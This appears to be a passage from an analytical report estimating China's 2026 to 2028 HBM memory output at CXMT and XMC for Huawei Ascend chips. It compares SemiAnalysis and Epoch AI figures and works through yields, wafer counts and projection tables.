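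The 960DT's specifications are at least compatible with the report. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian article, gives them as 288 gigabytes and 9.6 terabytes a second. Eight stacks of 36 gigabytes and 1.2 terabytes a second would provide exactly that, and the twelve-layer HBM3E that the South Korean companies sell has roughly those ratings. Customers could supply their own stacks only if the chip accepts a standard connection. Epoch AI makes the same assumption about the 950DT, since its estimate for 2026 includes 80,000 of them with smuggled HBM. A Huawei chip that is supposed to carry HiZQ may therefore contain foreign memory, so counting 950DTs is not enough to work out how much HBM China produces.

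In February 2027, Huawei will present a paper at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) on a custom HBM design that differs greatly from the standard. The design has built-in memory controllers and five wafers bonded directly together, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). It has 4,096 data lines in 64 channels, twice as many of each as the HBM4 standard, according to *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site すまほん!!.

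This approach would suit a company whose suppliers have older DRAM. To deliver 1 terabyte a second, a stack with 4,096 lines needs only 2 gigabits per second per line, compared with 8 for a stack with 1,024 lines. Bonding whole wafers also wastes less with five layers than with eight. If 90% of dies work and defects are independent, 59% of five-layer stacks work, compared with 43% of eight-layer stacks.

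Papers at this conference usually report measurements from working chips, so someone has probably made samples for Huawei. The title does not name a manufacturer, and nothing published so far connects the design to HiBL or HiZQ. The paper is good evidence that Huawei designs memory, but it gives no reason to raise estimates of production.

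## Estimates of yearly output and why they differ

Two research groups have published detailed estimates of the Chinese HBM available for Ascend chips in 2026. SemiAnalysis forecast about 2 million stacks, and Epoch AI estimated enough memory for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. In gigabytes, they imply nearly the same output for CXMT. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI took its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis. Neither group published a number for XMC, but Epoch AI's assumptions imply about 141,000 stacks.

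### SemiAnalysis's 2 million stacks

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They gave no figure for any other Chinese manufacturer. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 chips if none fail in final assembly, and 300,000 chips would take 2.4 million. If 20% of chips failed, 2 million stacks would be enough for only 200,000 working 910Cs.

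CXMT had plenty of DRAM capacity. Patel and colleagues thought China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its wafers. But CXMT had not yet installed the machines that convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, so their forecast depended mainly on how quickly they expected CXMT to install them and raise its yields. They called the forecast "somewhat conservative".

In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, published by SemiAnalysis in June 2026, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimated that only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expected HBM to take 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The 2025 figure is consistent with CXMT's filings, in which ordinary memory brought in about 99% of revenue.

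CXMT has good commercial reasons to keep its HBM allocation small. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary DRAM earns it much higher margins than HBM and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT did not mention HBM in its plans for the money from its share listing. The projected increase therefore relies partly on the Chinese government pushing CXMT to make more HBM, which Wang and colleagues include in their estimates.

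### Epoch AI's 240,000 chips

Epoch AI starts from those wafer figures and makes these assumptions:

- CXMT's HBM wafer starts rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026.
- Because of the five-month production lag, chips finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026.
- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM.
- XMC makes one-tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and Huawei gets all of it.
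- Each 950DT uses four stacks of 24 gigabytes.

Under these assumptions, for every 100 stacks that CXMT makes, Huawei receives 75 from CXMT and 10 from XMC. XMC would therefore supply 10 of every 85 stacks Huawei receives, or about 113,000 of the 960,000 stacks in the 240,000 chips.

XMC would have to make more than that, because some chips fail in final assembly. If the 20% failure rate that Epoch AI uses for older Ascend chips also applies to the 950DT, XMC's output would be about 141,000 stacks, or 3.4 million gigabytes. CXMT's would be 1.41 million stacks.

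That is well below SemiAnalysis's 2 million, but the stacks are bigger:

| | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's stacks in 2026 | 2 million | 1.41 million |
| Memory per stack | 16 GB | 24 GB |
| CXMT's total | 32 million GB | 34 million GB |

The 16 gigabytes per stack is an inference from the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes across eight stacks. If Patel and colleagues meant 24-gigabyte stacks, their total would be 48 million gigabytes.

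It is also possible to estimate the yield behind Epoch AI's result. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would start 360,000 wafers in a year. Epoch AI's timing adjustments cut output by a factor of four, which leaves the equivalent of 90,000. A wafer with 600 die sites of 2 gigabytes each could hold 1,200 gigabytes of HBM at perfect yield, or 108 million gigabytes for all 90,000 wafers. CXMT's 34 million gigabytes is 31% of that. (The dies in a 24-gigabyte stack hold 3 gigabytes each, but they are larger, so the total per wafer is about the same.)

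### CXMT's yields and delays

A combined yield of 31% is slightly optimistic. For eight-layer HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's dies work and 70% of stacks survive the later steps, or about 25% combined. They expect lower yields for twelve-layer stacks. CXMT's die yield is a problem because HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to meet stricter requirements. Stacking causes further losses because it can crack or warp the dies.

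The 20% to 30% yield for HBM3E comes from Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the matter. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. CXMT had sent customers a standard design and a second version with changes meant to improve the yield.

Reuters defined yield as the share of "chips" that meet specifications, which could mean dies or finished stacks. Finished stacks seem more likely, since Wang and colleagues put die yields in a mature process of the same generation at 85% to 90%, well above the 70% attributed to SK Hynix. If the figure refers to dies, stacking losses would reduce the yield further. For example, a 25% die yield and a 70% stacking yield would give an overall yield of 17.5%.

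If everything else stayed the same, a combined yield of 25% would lower Epoch AI's estimate from 240,000 chips to about 190,000, and a yield of 20% would lower it to about 150,000.

Delays could reduce the number much further. In spring 2025, Wang expected CXMT to begin mass production of HBM3 in the first half of 2026 (*Mapping China's HBM Advances*). Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later relayed a report that the project had been delayed to the second half. With a five-month lag, wafers started after July would be too late for chips finished in 2026. Limited production of HBM3E is due to begin only around the end of 2026, so most of that memory would reach finished chips in 2027.

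CXMT may have changed its plans rather than simply fallen behind. In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT would finish developing HBM3E in 2027, but the company was making small quantities by August 2026. Wang and colleagues wrote that June that CXMT was increasingly likely to skip HBM3 because customers wanted something more competitive for 2027. Moving engineers and machines to HBM3E could delay HBM3 and bring HBM3E forward.

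Epoch AI's estimate is probably too high for 2026. Downing found no Chinese company producing HBM in volume in late November, and 240,000 chips would require well over a million good stacks. The estimate could still be right despite these delays if CXMT is making a custom HBM for the 950DT while its standard products run late. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to have a custom HBM that departs from the industry standard, and reports about HBM3 and HBM3E might miss it.

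CXMT's revenue provides a rough check on estimates of its HBM output. According to TrendForce, LPDDR and DDR, the two main kinds of ordinary DRAM, brought in about 97.5% of that revenue, leaving 2.5% for everything else, including HBM. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT's revenue to exceed $16 billion in the first half of 2026. If the same split held in that period, its HBM sales were at most about $400 million. That would buy 27 million gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses to estimate smuggling, or 8 million at $50.

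This limit is too loose to rule out 34 million gigabytes for the whole year, but it probably overstates CXMT's HBM sales, because the 2.5% includes other products and HBM prices in China have been very high. Reuters reported that restricted HBM bought through unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price, and that CXMT's HBM3E would cost more than foreign equivalents.

### Higher estimates

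*CXMT to Dedicate 20% of Production to HBM3 in 2026* (2026) gives the highest specific figure, 60,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026, or 20% of CXMT's capacity. The short post was written with an AI coding tool and cites no source for the number. Wccftech also covered a report that CXMT would move a large part of its DRAM production to HBM3.

If CXMT processed 60,000 wafers a month for a full year at a 25% yield, it would make more than 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks, as many as China acquired from foreign suppliers before the export controls. Even if the report correctly described CXMT's plan early in the year, it is a poor guide to output, because in October CXMT was still preparing for limited production.

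This table compares the estimates. The last two rows are calculations from Epoch AI's assumptions, and Epoch AI has not published them as estimates.

| Source and date | Period | Companies | Unit | Combined yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2026 | CXMT | Stacks | Not given | About 2 million |
| *CXMT to Dedicate 20% of Production to HBM3 in 2026*, February 2026 | 2026 | CXMT | HBM wafers per month | Not given | 60,000 |
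| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | End of 2026 | CXMT | HBM wafers per month | About 25% | 30,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2026 | CXMT and XMC, Huawei's share only | Finished 950DTs | About 31%, calculated | 240,000 |
| Calculated from Epoch AI | 2026 | CXMT | Good 24 GB stacks | About 31% | 1.41 million |
| Calculated from Epoch AI | 2026 | XMC | Good 24 GB stacks | Same as CXMT's | 141,000 |

Most of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure year-end wafer capacity, some measure CXMT's output over the year, and others measure Huawei's share of that output. The 60,000-wafer claim differs from the others because it assumes that CXMT converts its factories at least twice as fast.

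Better public data may not be available soon. Wang acknowledged that his projections were based on limited information and said that South Korean analysts had the same problem. He also pointed out that SemiAnalysis had projected in January 2024 that CXMT could ship HBM3E by mid-2025, which was more than a year too early.

### How much of it is XMC's

The figure of 141,000 stacks for XMC depends almost entirely on Epoch AI's unexplained assumption that XMC makes one-tenth as much as CXMT. One-tenth of CXMT's 30,000 wafers is 3,000, which is also the monthly capacity that XMC planned in 2024. If the ratio comes from that plan, it is weak evidence of how much XMC is making.

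Here is how XMC's implied output changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | XMC's good stacks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 141,000 |
| Combined yield is 20% | 90,000 |
| No timing adjustments | 565,000 |
| XMC makes 5% as much as CXMT | 71,000 |
| XMC makes 20% as much as CXMT | 282,000 |
| XMC has not reached volume production | Close to zero |

Removing the timing adjustments raises the estimate most, but there is little reason to remove them. The ratio is the main uncertainty, because XMC may not be producing HBM in volume. Huawei's share of CXMT's memory doesn't affect XMC's output, but it greatly affects how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. If Huawei got 50% of CXMT's HBM instead of 75%, it could make about 170,000 950DTs.

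XMC would not need a large factory to make 141,000 stacks. At the same yield as CXMT, XMC would need about 9,000 DRAM wafers over the year, or 750 a month, which is a quarter of the planned capacity if the plan counts DRAM wafers. But XMC's yield might be very different, especially if it bonds whole wafers.

If CXMT supplies XMC's DRAM, those wafers may already be part of CXMT's 30,000 a month, in which case adding one-tenth for XMC would count the same memory twice.

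### Projections for 2027 and 2028

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's HBM capacity to reach 55,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures and lowers Huawei's share to 70% and then 65%, because other chip designers will want more of the memory. Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* named Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head among the companies already testing CXMT's HBM3E, which they could use in products in 2027.

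Epoch AI mostly reports its projections as computing power, but one of its scenarios implies a figure for Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028. In that scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic supply that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. This works out to about 2.7 billion gigabytes of smuggled memory, which implies a domestic supply of about 270 million gigabytes.

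| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers per month at year-end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Wafers started in time for that year's chips | 90,000 | 385,000 | 730,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Combined yield | 31% | 36% | 41% |
| Chinese HBM for Huawei | 29 million GB | 130 million GB | 270 million GB |
| XMC's part of that | 3 million GB | 17 million GB | 36 million GB |

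The first and third rows are the published assumptions, and the rest are calculations. The wafer totals for 2027 and 2028 assume that capacity grows steadily during each year. The 2028 yield is the one needed to reach 270 million gigabytes, and the 2027 yield is halfway between the other two.

In these projections, Huawei's supply grows about ninefold in two years, mostly because CXMT starts eight times as many wafers. Even if the yield were still 25% in 2028, Huawei would get about 160 million gigabytes, more than five times the 2026 figure. The projections therefore depend more on CXMT installing equipment than on improving its yields. Wang estimated in 2025 that CXMT had stockpiled enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027. If so, much of the growth in 2028 would require machines that CXMT had not yet bought, and export controls cover some of them.

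The lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way to print chip patterns, is less likely to stop CXMT in this period. Zakaria expects CXMT to manage without it for two more generations of DRAM by printing the finest patterns in several passes, as Micron did.

XMC's projected growth is harder to believe. To supply 36 million gigabytes in 2028 at a 41% yield, XMC would need about 6,000 DRAM wafers a month, twice its planned capacity. Epoch AI sets XMC's output at one-tenth of CXMT's throughout, so its projection for XMC grows with CXMT's output whether or not XMC expands its factory.

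Even with this growth, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM would be enough for Ascend chips with only about 1% of the computing power of Nvidia's 2028 output. Its projections for 2030 are much rougher. CXMT's HBM capacity could be ten times its level at the end of 2026, and in an optimistic scenario, all Chinese manufacturers together reach 600,000 HBM wafers a month, an 18-fold increase. Epoch AI expects XMC, Fujian Jinhua and SwaySure to have meaningful HBM capacity by then but does not estimate how much each would make.
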